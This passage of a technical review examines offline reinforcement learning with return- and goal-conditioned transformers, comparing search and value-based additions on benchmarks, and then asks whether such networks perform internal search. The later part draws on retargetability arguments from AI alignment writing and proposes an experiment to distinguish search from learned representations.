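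That comparison would be the most informative next step. Researchers could take one set of recordings, confirm that no run contains the test pairs, and train plain imitation, imitation with augmentation and imitation with self-prediction, each at several network sizes. The recorded moves at every junction should depend on the goal, so that no shortcut leads to the right place by accident, and the tests should require between one and eight joins. If plain imitation improved steadily with size, that would be strong evidence that scale alone is enough. If only the other two improved, plain imitation would be missing a training signal that links separate runs.

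## Does adding search or learned values to the same model remove the failures?

Search and learned values both estimate what an action will lead to, which a conditioned model does not do. The fairest test would keep the recorded data and the network fixed and change only how the target is handled. Most experiments also change the network's inputs or its training, so part of any gain may come from those changes.

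### Planning with a model of whole runs

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a transformer to predict entire recorded runs instead of only the actions. Their Trajectory Transformer receives a run as a list of numbers that gives, for each step, every state measurement, every motor command, the reward and the return-to-go. A robot with 11 state measurements and 3 motors therefore needs 16 numbers per step. Each number goes into one of 100 bins, and the network predicts the next bin from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word.

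The operator does not request a return. A procedure called beam search, which engineers also use to generate text, chooses each action:

1. The model receives the last few steps and the current state.
2. It generates many possible next steps. Each contains an action from the most probable fifth of the bins, the state most likely to follow, the reward and the return-to-go.
3. The procedure scores each candidate by adding the predicted rewards so far to the predicted return from there on, and keeps the best 256.
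4. It extends these plans by another step and scores them again, until they are 15 steps long.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and the procedure starts again from the new state.

Suppose that in the nine-square maze every recorded run from A wandered and earned 4, while runs from C went through B and E to F and the exit. When the search extends a plan from A to E, the model can propose both moves recorded there. Turning left to D scores −3 + 7 = 4, and turning right to F scores −3 + 9 = 6. The search keeps the plan through F, and the robot earns more than any recorded run from A. This works only if the model proposes turning right when the robot came from A, and a transformer that relies heavily on the history might not.

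Search also helps in the four-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where the ideal conditioned model usually makes the bad first move for any request up to 10 points. Suppose the model's predicted returns equal the recorded averages. With one step of lookahead, the good first move scores 0.11 and the bad one 0.5, because the recorded agent usually stopped early after the good move. If each plan continues for one more step, the scores become 1 + 0.11 = 1.11 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Searching two steps ahead therefore selects the good move, using the same recordings.

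Janner and colleagues tested their planner on the D4RL benchmark:

| Method | Walking and running, average of nine datasets | AntMaze, average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 11.8 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| IQL | not reported | 63.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 | not reported |
| Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-function | not reported | 84.0 |

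The planner beat the Decision Transformer by only a small margin on the walking and running tasks, and the choice of bins changed its score by more than that margin. With bins of equal width instead of equal probability, it averaged 72.6.

In AntMaze, the robot earns nothing until it reaches the goal, so returns predicted from recorded behaviour gave the planner's search too little guidance. Janner and colleagues replaced them with the Q-function from IQL, and the planner scored about 21 points higher than IQL's own policy, which used the same Q-function. Janner and colleagues suggest that planning is less sensitive to errors in a Q-function than a policy trained to follow it. Both methods still needed dynamic programming to connect the recorded runs.

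The same design can also pursue a goal. Janner and colleagues put the desired final state at the start of the sequence and used beam search, without rewards, to find the most probable run that ends there. The model reached 94% of the goals on grid maps that were not in the training data. It is unclear how much the search contributed, because some of the training recordings came from an agent that could already reach goals and there is no score without the search.

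### Plans that count on luck

Beam search scores each action together with the outcome the model generated for it. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the Trajectory Transformer over-optimistic, like the Decision Transformer, because the search favours plans in which the environment happens to respond well.

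Suppose a search chooses between the gamble, which returns 100 with probability 0.01, and a safe action that always returns 10. It generates 256 candidates, half of them gambles, and samples an outcome for each. If any gamble wins, the search picks it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%. A wider search makes this worse, because with 1,000 candidate gambles a win is almost certain.

The settings that Janner and colleagues published reduce this problem by using only the most probable next state. The search would then predict that the gamble loses and choose the safe action. But it would also ignore large losses that are less probable. An action that earns 1 point 60% of the time and loses 100 otherwise would score higher than doing nothing, although it loses 39.4 points on average.

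One remedy is to generate many outcomes for each action and average them, which estimates the action's Q-value. Villaflor and colleagues use separate transformers for the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so that a search can choose the actions without also choosing the responses. This did better than either of the original methods in a simplified driving task.

### Generating better runs before training

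Search can also take place before training. Zhou and colleagues call their version model-based return-conditioned supervised learning. It has four steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the recorded actions from the current state alone, and another to predict the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded starting state and alternate between the two networks until they have produced a complete imagined run.
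3. Keep the run only if its predicted return is higher than any in the recordings.
4. Train an ordinary return-conditioned policy on the runs that remain.

In the warehouse example, half of the imagined runs from A would turn east at the crossing and reach B. The training data would then include the missing combination of start and result, so conditioning would work as usual, without bootstrapping.

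In the maze where the best recorded run earned 71.8 and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, the method averaged 91.5. Its scores varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The best of the value-based methods averaged 77.9 but had a standard deviation of 41.9. The method also did best on the robot-arm tasks, where each recording shows only half of the job:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitation from the current state | Method of Zhou and colleagues |
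|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a tray | 0% | 7% | 48% |
| Take an object from a closed drawer | 0% | 38% | 51% |
| Take an object from a blocked drawer | 0% | 61% | 68% |

The imitation column shows that some stitching happens without search, because a network with no memory of how the run began can do the second half of a job after the first. On the blocked drawer, the further 7-point gain is within the variation between training runs.

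The method has to produce a good run by chance before it can keep one. If a route passes ten junctions and the recorded agents chose the right turn half the time at each, only about one imagined run in 1,024 makes every turn correctly. In the four-state world, if the best recorded result is modest, most imagined runs that beat it would still start with the bad move, so the new policy would learn that move too. Beam search avoids this by discarding weak plans at every step instead of judging only finished runs.

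Step 3 also favours runs that were lucky or in which the prediction network made a mistake that helped the agent. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments as an open problem.

### Conditioning on an advantage

In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) condition a transformer on an advantage instead of the return-to-go, as Physical Intelligence later did with its robots. They first estimate values by dynamic programming, using only recorded actions. Then they label every step with its advantage and train the transformer to predict the action from the history and this label.

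A small extra network learns to predict the highest advantage in the data for each state, and its output becomes the target at test time, so the operator no longer has to choose one. With the paper's setting of 0.98, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes predictions towards the top of the recorded range.

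The new labels leave out luck. If the recorded agent took the safe action and the gamble equally often, its average was 5.5 points. The safe action then has an advantage of 4.5, and every gamble has an advantage of −4.5, whether it won or lost. In the puzzle game 2048, the advantage-conditioned model learned to make the winning tile every time, while the Decision Transformer learned a worse policy. The advantage-conditioned model also did better than ESPER, the clustering method of Paster and colleagues.

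On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets, the model averaged 79.6, against 72.2 for a Decision Transformer that Gao and colleagues trained themselves. It scored lower on Walker's training-history dataset, 56.1 against 59.4. The labels may not account for all of the gain, because the network design also changed. When Gao and colleagues gave the new labels to the original transformer design, training became unstable and scores fell.

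Learned values are a weakness when rewards come late. On four datasets where the whole reward arrived at the end of the run, the Decision Transformer averaged 88.0 and the advantage-conditioned model 81.7, while IQL averaged 62.7 and CQL 13.4. For these tasks, Gao and colleagues had switched to a way of calculating advantages that is close to the return-to-go. They used a third way for the ordinary walking tasks, so an engineer has to know the kind of task before labelling the data.

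### Requesting the best value in the data

*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to goals without bootstrapping. The model receives the state, the goal and an estimate of how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach the goal after a given action. It also learns to predict the highest such probability for each state and goal, and conditions on that prediction at test time. In the warehouse, a robot at A that goes north has a probability of 1/2 of reaching B if it then follows the blended policy, so a model conditioned on 1/2 should go north.

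This argument has a gap. The probabilities come from a generative network trained on goals that the same run later reached. No run connects A with B, so a perfectly trained network would give that pair a probability of zero, not 1/2. The method's success on such pairs probably depends on how the network generalises between nearby goals.

It helps considerably. In the mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built to require stitching, it improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer on every task, and usually did better than adding new goals to the training data. A return-conditioned version averaged 52.7 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 21.1 for the Decision Transformer, 61.9 for CQL and 72.0 for IQL. On the four medium and large mazes, where the Decision Transformer scored below 1, it scored between 30 and 52. These are each method's best scores rather than its final ones, so an operator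 who cannot test in the environment should expect lower scores.

Lei and colleagues prove that the predicted maximum approaches the highest value among the recorded actions, but it cannot be used to find a better action that nobody took. Making the penalty on errors more lopsided should bring the prediction closer to that maximum, but it sometimes reduced performance. They suspect the network overfit to a few excessively large values.

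### A critic during training

A model can also use a learned value while keeping the return the operator requested. In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a critic to predict the average and spread of the returns that follow an action. They then train a Decision Transformer with a penalty that grows with the gap between the requested return and the critic's average for the transformer's chosen action. This discourages the transformer from answering a request for 100 points with a gamble that averages 1, even if one recorded gamble scored 100.

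They tested this on a two-armed slot machine. The setup is much like Brandfonbrener and colleagues' world in which the recorded agent rarely took the good action, so ideal conditioning again averages 0.5. When the better arm paid 90% of the time, the critic-guided model came close to the best possible average of 0.9, while the Decision Transformer and two kinds of imitation did not.

With the critic, the model also followed the requested return more closely than the Decision Transformer did, for requests ranging from zero up to the usual target. This is a useful difference from the variants in Yang and Zhang's tests that simply maximised a Q-value.

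It averaged 82.4 on the nine walking and running datasets, against 77.7 for the Decision Transformer. About 70% of the gain came from Hopper's mediocre dataset, and the researchers tuned extra settings that the critic added. The critic learns from the complete returns of recorded runs, so it has no direct way to pass information from one run to another. The AntMaze results cover only the smallest maze, where the model scored 71 on both datasets and the Decision Transformer scored 61 and 55.

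### Actions that nobody took

All of these methods choose recorded actions or ones close to them. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* isolates this limitation in a test with one state and one decision. The action is a number a, and the reward is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. The recordings contain only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, which earn less than 0.75.

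The Decision Transformer could not choose a better action than these, and a version that predicts its own target return could not either. A Q-function trained on the same data fitted the reward well, including in the gap. The method, Action Gradient, starts from the transformer's action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the Q-value:

new a = a + η × (slope of Q at a)

Here η sets the step size. After several steps, the procedure carries out the action with the highest Q-value among those it passed through. With an exact Q-function and η = 0.1, an action of 0.6 becomes 0.48 after one step, 0.384 after two, and about 0.06 after ten, which raises the reward from 0.64 to 0.996.

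The test favours the method because the reward is smooth. If the true reward were −5 for any action between −0.3 and 0.3, the recordings would be identical, so the Q-function would presumably still peak at 0 and the procedure would move straight into the bad region. Action Gradient therefore still extrapolates, but with the Q-function instead of the policy.

Of these methods, Action Gradient comes closest to the strict comparison because it changes only the test-time procedure, not the trained transformer. It raised the Decision Transformer's average score on six D4RL datasets from 59.3 to 64.5. Most of the gain came from the two Walker datasets, and the score on HalfCheetah's mediocre dataset fell slightly. The researchers' explanation is that the transformer cannot stitch recorded runs together, so after an improved action it steers back to one of them.

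A variant that predicts which return to request in each state raised the average score over nine datasets from 78.8 to 84.2, but lowered the score in the largest of three simple mazes from 47.4 to 32.2. Large steps also reduced performance on most datasets examined.

### The costs of explicit search

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also favours plans whose value is overestimated. Suppose 256 plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking plan will appear about 2.8 points better than it is. Janner and colleagues compare maximising reward under a learned model to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make mistakes. They reduce this problem by drawing actions from the model's own predictions, which keeps plans near the recorded behaviour. This also prevents the search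 from finding the action at 0 in the single-state test.

Search also takes far more computation than a Decision Transformer, which needs a single pass through its network to choose an action. For the robot with 16 numbers per step, 256 plans of 15 steps contain 61,440 predicted numbers, all for one action. The Trajectory Transformer could take several seconds per action when its input was long, which is too slow for real-time control of most physical systems, according to its paper. Shorter or fewer plans worked equally well in many environments. The bins also limit how precisely the model can predict a state or set a motor.

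The value-based additions avoid most of this computation at test time. Advantage conditioning and critic guidance need only a pass through the trained networks, and Action Gradient adds a few evaluations of the Q-function. But these methods require training a value function first, and its errors affect every later choice.

| Addition | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with returns predicted from the recordings | The choice of target, and good returns that are rare in the data | Luck, and long routes where the only reward comes at the end |
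| Beam search with a learned Q-function | Long routes that join separate runs | Luck within the planned steps, and slow decisions |
| Imagined runs, then conditioning | Missing combinations of start and result, and returns above the data | Luck, and good runs that are too rare to generate by chance |
| Advantage conditioning | Luck and, through dynamic programming, joining runs | Rewards that come late, and actions that nobody took |
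| Q-conditioned maximisation | Much of the failure to join runs | A gap to value-based methods in large mazes, and actions that nobody took |
| Critic guidance | Luck, and weak response to the requested return | Joining runs over long routes |
| Action Gradient | Better actions close to recorded ones | Joining runs, and any region where the Q-function is wrong |

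## What these failures show about search inside a network

Beam search and the other planning procedures described so far run outside the network, in code that engineers wrote. A network might also learn to search during training. Its layers could represent the available moves, compute where each one leads and output the one that best serves the target. From outside, it would look like any other conditioned model because it would still take in a state and a target and output an action.

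AI alignment researchers have proposed retargetability as a sign of internal search. A system that searches should pursue a new target competently when only the target changes. By this argument, a conditioned model that fails on unseen targets probably does not search, but some of the failures support that conclusion much better than others.

### The retargetability argument

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. His standard example is A*, an algorithm for finding short routes. Planning a different trip requires changing only the start or end point.

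A search process can work with partial plans instead of listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the A* algorithm finds routes to places in between and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to extend. The estimate comes from a simplified version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, and its length is a useful guide to any goal.

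Wentworth argues that training favours this kind of process because it is compact. For example, in a warehouse with 100 junctions in a 10 × 10 grid, a table of the best first move for every start and goal needs 9,900 entries, while a map of the 180 aisles plus one search routine gives the same answers. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so training is more likely to find it. Search also breaks a problem into smaller ones, such as reaching a junction on the way, and each has its own goal, so the routine has to accept different goals.

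His earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a use for this. If developers could locate the search process inside a network, and the network's own representation of the goal they want, they could write that goal into the search's input. This would remove the risk that the network had learned to pursue some other goal, although they would still have to choose the right one.

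An operator can change a conditioned model's target without editing the network, because the target is already an input. This makes conditioned models convenient for testing whether a network contains general-purpose search connected to its target input. A network with such search should handle new targets, so failure on new targets is evidence against it.

The backward version needs extra assumptions, because a network that searches could still fail if the target is impossible, if the network misreads it, if the target never reaches the search process, or if the network has not learned where the necessary moves lead. Training may also have rewarded something other than reaching the target. Bayes' rule shows how much these possibilities matter:

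odds of search after a failure = odds before × P(failure | search) / P(failure | no search)

Suppose a network with internal search would fail some test 10% of the time and a network without it 90% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the network searches internally by nine. If both kinds of network would certainly fail, a failure does not change the odds.

### Objections to the argument

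Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained networks will contain retargetable search. One called the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. The same commenter pointed out that a network with 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be proposing good plans, and giving the search a new goal would not necessarily change which plans the network proposes.

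Wentworth replied that search need not mean brute force. Methods like the straight-line estimate generate shortcuts automatically, and these shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. The commenter answered that if a network had one fixed goal, training would strongly favor shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth said he meant a search routine that the rest of the network calls with many different subgoals. The commenter accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected trained systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

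Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that searches through moves using rules of thumb that only predict who will win. Someone could change its goal to having as many pawns as possible at any one point in the game, but those rules would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Someone replying agreed that specialised systems will have such shortcuts, but argued that they will not be the generally capable systems that pose the greatest danger.

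The chess engine Stockfish undoubtedly searches, but it would do badly on a goal it wasn't built for, so failing on a new goal doesn't show that a system does no search. A model's failure on new targets is evidence against general-purpose search, but much weaker evidence against search for a fixed purpose.

Researchers also disagree about what "search" means. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody has a clear definition, and that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as anything that turns a wide range of goals into good plans, however it does so. By that definition, a system that cannot handle new goals lacks general-purpose search, and its failure reveals nothing more about how it works. If search instead means generating candidates and scoring them against a target, what a failure shows about the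 mechanism is an empirical question, and each kind of failure needs its own assessment.

### Luck, and other failures of a perfect predictor

In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, a model asked for 1 point will, a third of the time, take a gamble that loses on average. A network with internal search would do the same if training had worked. It could even choose the gamble by searching, for example by simulating 300 runs like the recorded ones, keeping the 150 that earned 1 point and finding that 50 of those had gambled.

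Training discourages better choices. On the steps labelled with 1 point, a network that gambles a third of the time has an average prediction loss of 0.64. A network that worked out the best plan and took the safe action 99% of the time and the small gamble 1% of the time would have a loss of 1.54. If a network had learned to choose the safe action, further training would teach it to gamble again.

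Networks that search and networks that don't both fail here, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the failure is no evidence about whether a network searches. The same holds for the four-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where the ideal conditioned model usually makes the bad first move. In both cases the formula for the ideal policy has a definite value, and a well-trained network matches it regardless of how it computes its output. The method of computation can affect behaviour only where the formula is undefined or where training has not brought the network close to it.

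### Returns above the data

The formula is undefined for a return higher than any in the data, so search could make a difference there. But if a model collapses when asked for such a return, several possible explanations are compatible with search.

Nguyen and colleagues note that matching every requested return can be hard or even impossible, depending on the dataset and the environment. In the nine-square maze, no route from A earns more than 6 points. If the request is for 20, a search for the closest match would return a route worth 6. A search for exactly 20 would find nothing, and the action would then depend on how the network handles an empty result. Even an achievable return may require an action that no recorded agent took, so that no learned transition leads to it.

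The network may also encode the requested return badly. Its first layers turn that number into internal signals before any search could begin, and they were trained only on returns from the recorded range. A request beyond that range could produce a signal unlike any from training, so even a competent search process would receive a meaningless goal. This explanation is especially plausible for the collapse of the RvS network, because its target drifts further from the data whenever the robot falls behind.

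Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a return that is common in the training data but never follows the state being tested. In the three-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, for example, a return of 1 is achievable from s0 but occurs only in runs from s1. The number 1 appears many times in the training data, so a failure is much harder to attribute to an unfamiliar input.

### Ignored targets

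The Decision Transformer's score probably stays steady at extreme targets because the target return has little influence on its actions, as experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Tanaka and colleagues suggest. The steady score is therefore not evidence of retargetability, which requires behaviour to change to suit a new target.

A network can ignore its target return or goal with little increase in prediction loss. Suppose the target affects the recorded action at only one step in 50, where it decides between two equally common moves. Ignoring it then raises the average loss by log 2 / 50, or about 0.014 per step. Because using the target reduces the loss so little, training may never teach the network to use it properly.

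Such a network could still search for ways to reach a goal of its own. If the recordings came from an agent that planned its way to a high score, imitating them well might require some planning, with that goal fixed in the network's weights. Changing the requested return would not change that goal. So when a network ignores its target, this is good evidence that the input does not retarget it, but poor evidence about whether it searches for ways to reach a fixed goal.

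A simple check is to hold the state constant, vary the target and count how often the action changes. Some conditioned models do respond to the target, as in the 2021 experiments of Chen and colleagues, but mostly when it lies within the range of the training data. A good predictor should respond to those targets whether or not it searches.

### Unseen pairs of start and goal

Failure on an unseen pair of start and goal is the most informative, because it has the fewest alternative explanations. In the warehouse with the crossing, the network has seen A as a starting point and B as a goal, and a search over the recorded moves would find the route between them in two steps.

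Ghugare and colleagues' small Decision Transformers relied on simple shortcuts in a five-state world of this kind, and all ten failed when the shortcuts no longer worked. A network with a search process connected to its goal would have had very few states to search, so the objection that search takes too much computation does not apply.

A network that searches could still fail in two ways. One is that it has not learned where its moves lead. Imitation trains a network to predict the recorded action, and the objective does not require it to predict the next state. A network without that knowledge cannot plan, but adding a model of the environment might be enough to fix this.

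The attempt may also lead into unfamiliar situations. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test closed if every solution can stay within states that occurred in training, and open if good solutions are likely to leave them. They also distinguish exact stitching, where the recorded runs share a state at which they can be joined, from generalised stitching, where they share no such state. An exact and closed test is the cleanest for diagnosing search. Their task of moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter is exact but open when there are several boxes, and their task of moving more boxes than in training is closed but generalised. Only the one-box version of the first task comes close to being both exact and closed, and the agents that attempted it were not conditioned imitators.

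These failures also come from small networks with a handful of goals. A six-row table fits the warehouse recordings perfectly, so the compactness argument gives no reason to expect search there. Larger networks trained on harder tasks may differ. Bortkiewicz and colleagues cite recurrent networks that learned plan-like computation while playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although those networks learned by trial and error. The failures are therefore fairly strong evidence that these particular models did not search over learned transitions, but weak evidence that conditioned training could never produce one that does.

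### Success without search

A conditioned model can also succeed on a new target without searching, in at least five ways.

- It can replay. Paster and colleagues observe that in a deterministic task an agent can repeat a promising sequence of recorded actions, since the same actions always have the same results.
- It can interpolate. A network trained on a robot that walks at 1 and 3 metres per second may produce a walk at 2 by blending the two.
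- It can follow a shortcut that happens to suit the new target, as three of Ghugare and colleagues' networks did.
- It can use a well-structured representation, which makes a distant goal resemble a nearer one on the way to it.
- It can retrieve an answer computed during training. A Q-network trained by temporal-difference learning carries out the backward calculation as it learns, and at test time it only compares the stored values.

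Of these, representations are the hardest to tell apart from search. Lawson and colleagues used them to improve imitation on unseen pairs without planning or generating new runs. The effect resembles choosing an intermediate goal, but the network never compares intermediate goals.

The drop in success on longer journeys through the mazes also does not show whether the network searches. Success would fall with distance if the vectors lost precision for places far apart, but it would fall in a similar way if the network searched with a slightly wrong map. If it predicted each move correctly 99% of the time, it would predict a 10-move route without error 90% of the time and a 40-move route 67% of the time.

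### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The result bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not, because the world is its own best model.

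The setting has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the full state, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach F, then return to E", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

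The proof recovers the environment's probabilities by giving the agent choices and observing its first move. Suppose the floor of the nine-square maze is icy, and a move to the right from E reaches F with probability 0.7. An experimenter who does not know this number gives the robot the following goal, for some number k:

The agent's goal is either to go up first and then reach F on at most k of its next 100 attempts to move right from E, or to go down first and then reach F on more than k of those attempts.

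The robot's first move commits it to one option. The chance of at most 69 successes in 100 attempts is 45%, and the chance of at most 70 is 54%. A robot that always picks the likelier option therefore goes down when k is 69 and up when k is 70. The experimenter tries different values of k, finds where the choice switches, and concludes that the probability of success is close to 0.7. The same procedure works for every move from every square.

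Write P for the true probability of a transition. The theorem states that the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, goals of depth 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.07. Raising the failure rate to 0.9 increases it to 0.21, but with goals of depth 10,000 it falls to 0.02. An agent that often fails must therefore still have learned an accurate model if it does even moderately well on very long tasks. In a deterministic world every P is 0 or 1, so the bound is zero.

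The result no longer holds if every goal concerns only the state immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent optimal for such goals give no useful bound on any transition probability. A choice between two actions shows which is more likely to work, but the chosen action could have almost any probability of success.

The procedure was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using an agent trained on random behaviour. The agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals at every depth tested. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

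The original theorem covers only agents that always take the same action in the same circumstances, whereas conditioned models usually output probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction for failure rates below one half, although the estimates from a randomising agent are less accurate. It also extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything and shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

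### Why a world model is not yet search

The theorem's main limitation, as Richens and colleagues state, is that it shows the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions perfectly by looking up its moves in a book that lists the best first move for every situation and goal the theorem covers. An experimenter could reconstruct the environment's probabilities by questioning the agent, but the agent would never predict a state or compare two plans. Whoever compiled the book may have searched, but the agent would only read out the results. A book for long goals would be impossibly large, so a real agent that met the conditions would need something more compact, and search is one candidate. This compactness argument is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

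The term "world model" causes some confusion. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for predictors of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. A network could have such an approximation without any procedure that chains transitions into a route and compares the result with a target.

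The theorem has little direct bearing on conditioned models because they do not meet its conditions. Training a model to reach single states does not prepare it for goals that involve long sequences and either-or choices, and these models already fail on some simple pairs. Their failure also does not show that they lack a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its environment well but miss its goals because it plans badly, and that their procedure could then underestimate its knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the models that fail on unseen pairs lack a world model or the ability to search one.

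### A test that would tell them apart

None of the experiments described so far satisfies all the conditions that a clear answer requires. One that did could use a deterministic warehouse of 100 junctions, with walls placed at random so that heading straight for the goal often leads to a dead end. Each junction would have an arbitrary label instead of coordinates. The recordings would consist of runs of at most eight moves, and would have to meet these requirements:

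1. Every possible move appears in some run, so the recordings contain the complete map.
2. Every junction appears often both as a starting point and as a goal, so no test input is unfamiliar.
3. No run leads from any test start to its test goal, although a route exists.
4. At every junction on a test route, the recorded moves differ according to the goal, so a model that ignores the goal cannot succeed reliably.

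Pairs more than eight moves apart meet the third requirement automatically. Researchers should also withhold some closer pairs, to separate the effect of a new pairing from that of a longer journey. The model should receive only the current junction and the goal, because a long history or a large number of remaining moves would also be unfamiliar to it.

The main comparison would be an explicit planner that builds a map from the same recordings and finds the shortest route by ordinary search. It should reach every goal. If it did not, the recordings would lack information needed to reach some goals, and the test would be unfair. Another comparison would be a model trained without being given a goal. On a route with five two-way junctions where the recorded robots went each way equally often, it would reach the goal one time in 32.

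Researchers would train one more copy of the conditioned model to also predict the next junction, to measure how well it has learned the map. They could instead train a separate probe on the original model's internal signals, but Richens and colleagues warn that such methods can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe.

| Result on withheld pairs, if the planner succeeds | Most likely explanation |
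|---|---|
| The model takes the same action whatever the goal | The target input is not connected to the choice of action |
| The model responds to the goal but fails, and predicts the next junction badly | It has not learned the map |
| The model responds to the goal but fails, and predicts the next junction well | It has learned the map but does not search it |
| The model succeeds on close pairs only | Well-structured representations, or a search of limited length |
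| The model succeeds at every distance | Search, or very accurate representations |

The last two results suggest a further experiment, in which the layout changes from run to run and the model receives a list of the open aisles. Twenty aisles that can each be open or closed give about a million layouts, too many for training to cover, so researchers could test the model on layouts it has never seen. Distances learned for one layout would be wrong for another, so the network would have to work out the route from the list.

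The number of layers would then hint at how it does so. If each layer extends a route by one junction, a network with 6 layers could plan about 6 moves ahead and one with 12 layers about 12. If success dropped sharply at a certain distance, and that distance grew with the number of layers, this would suggest step-by-step computation. Imprecise representations would more likely cause a gradual decline. A more efficient procedure might double its reach with every layer, so researchers would need to compare networks of several depths.
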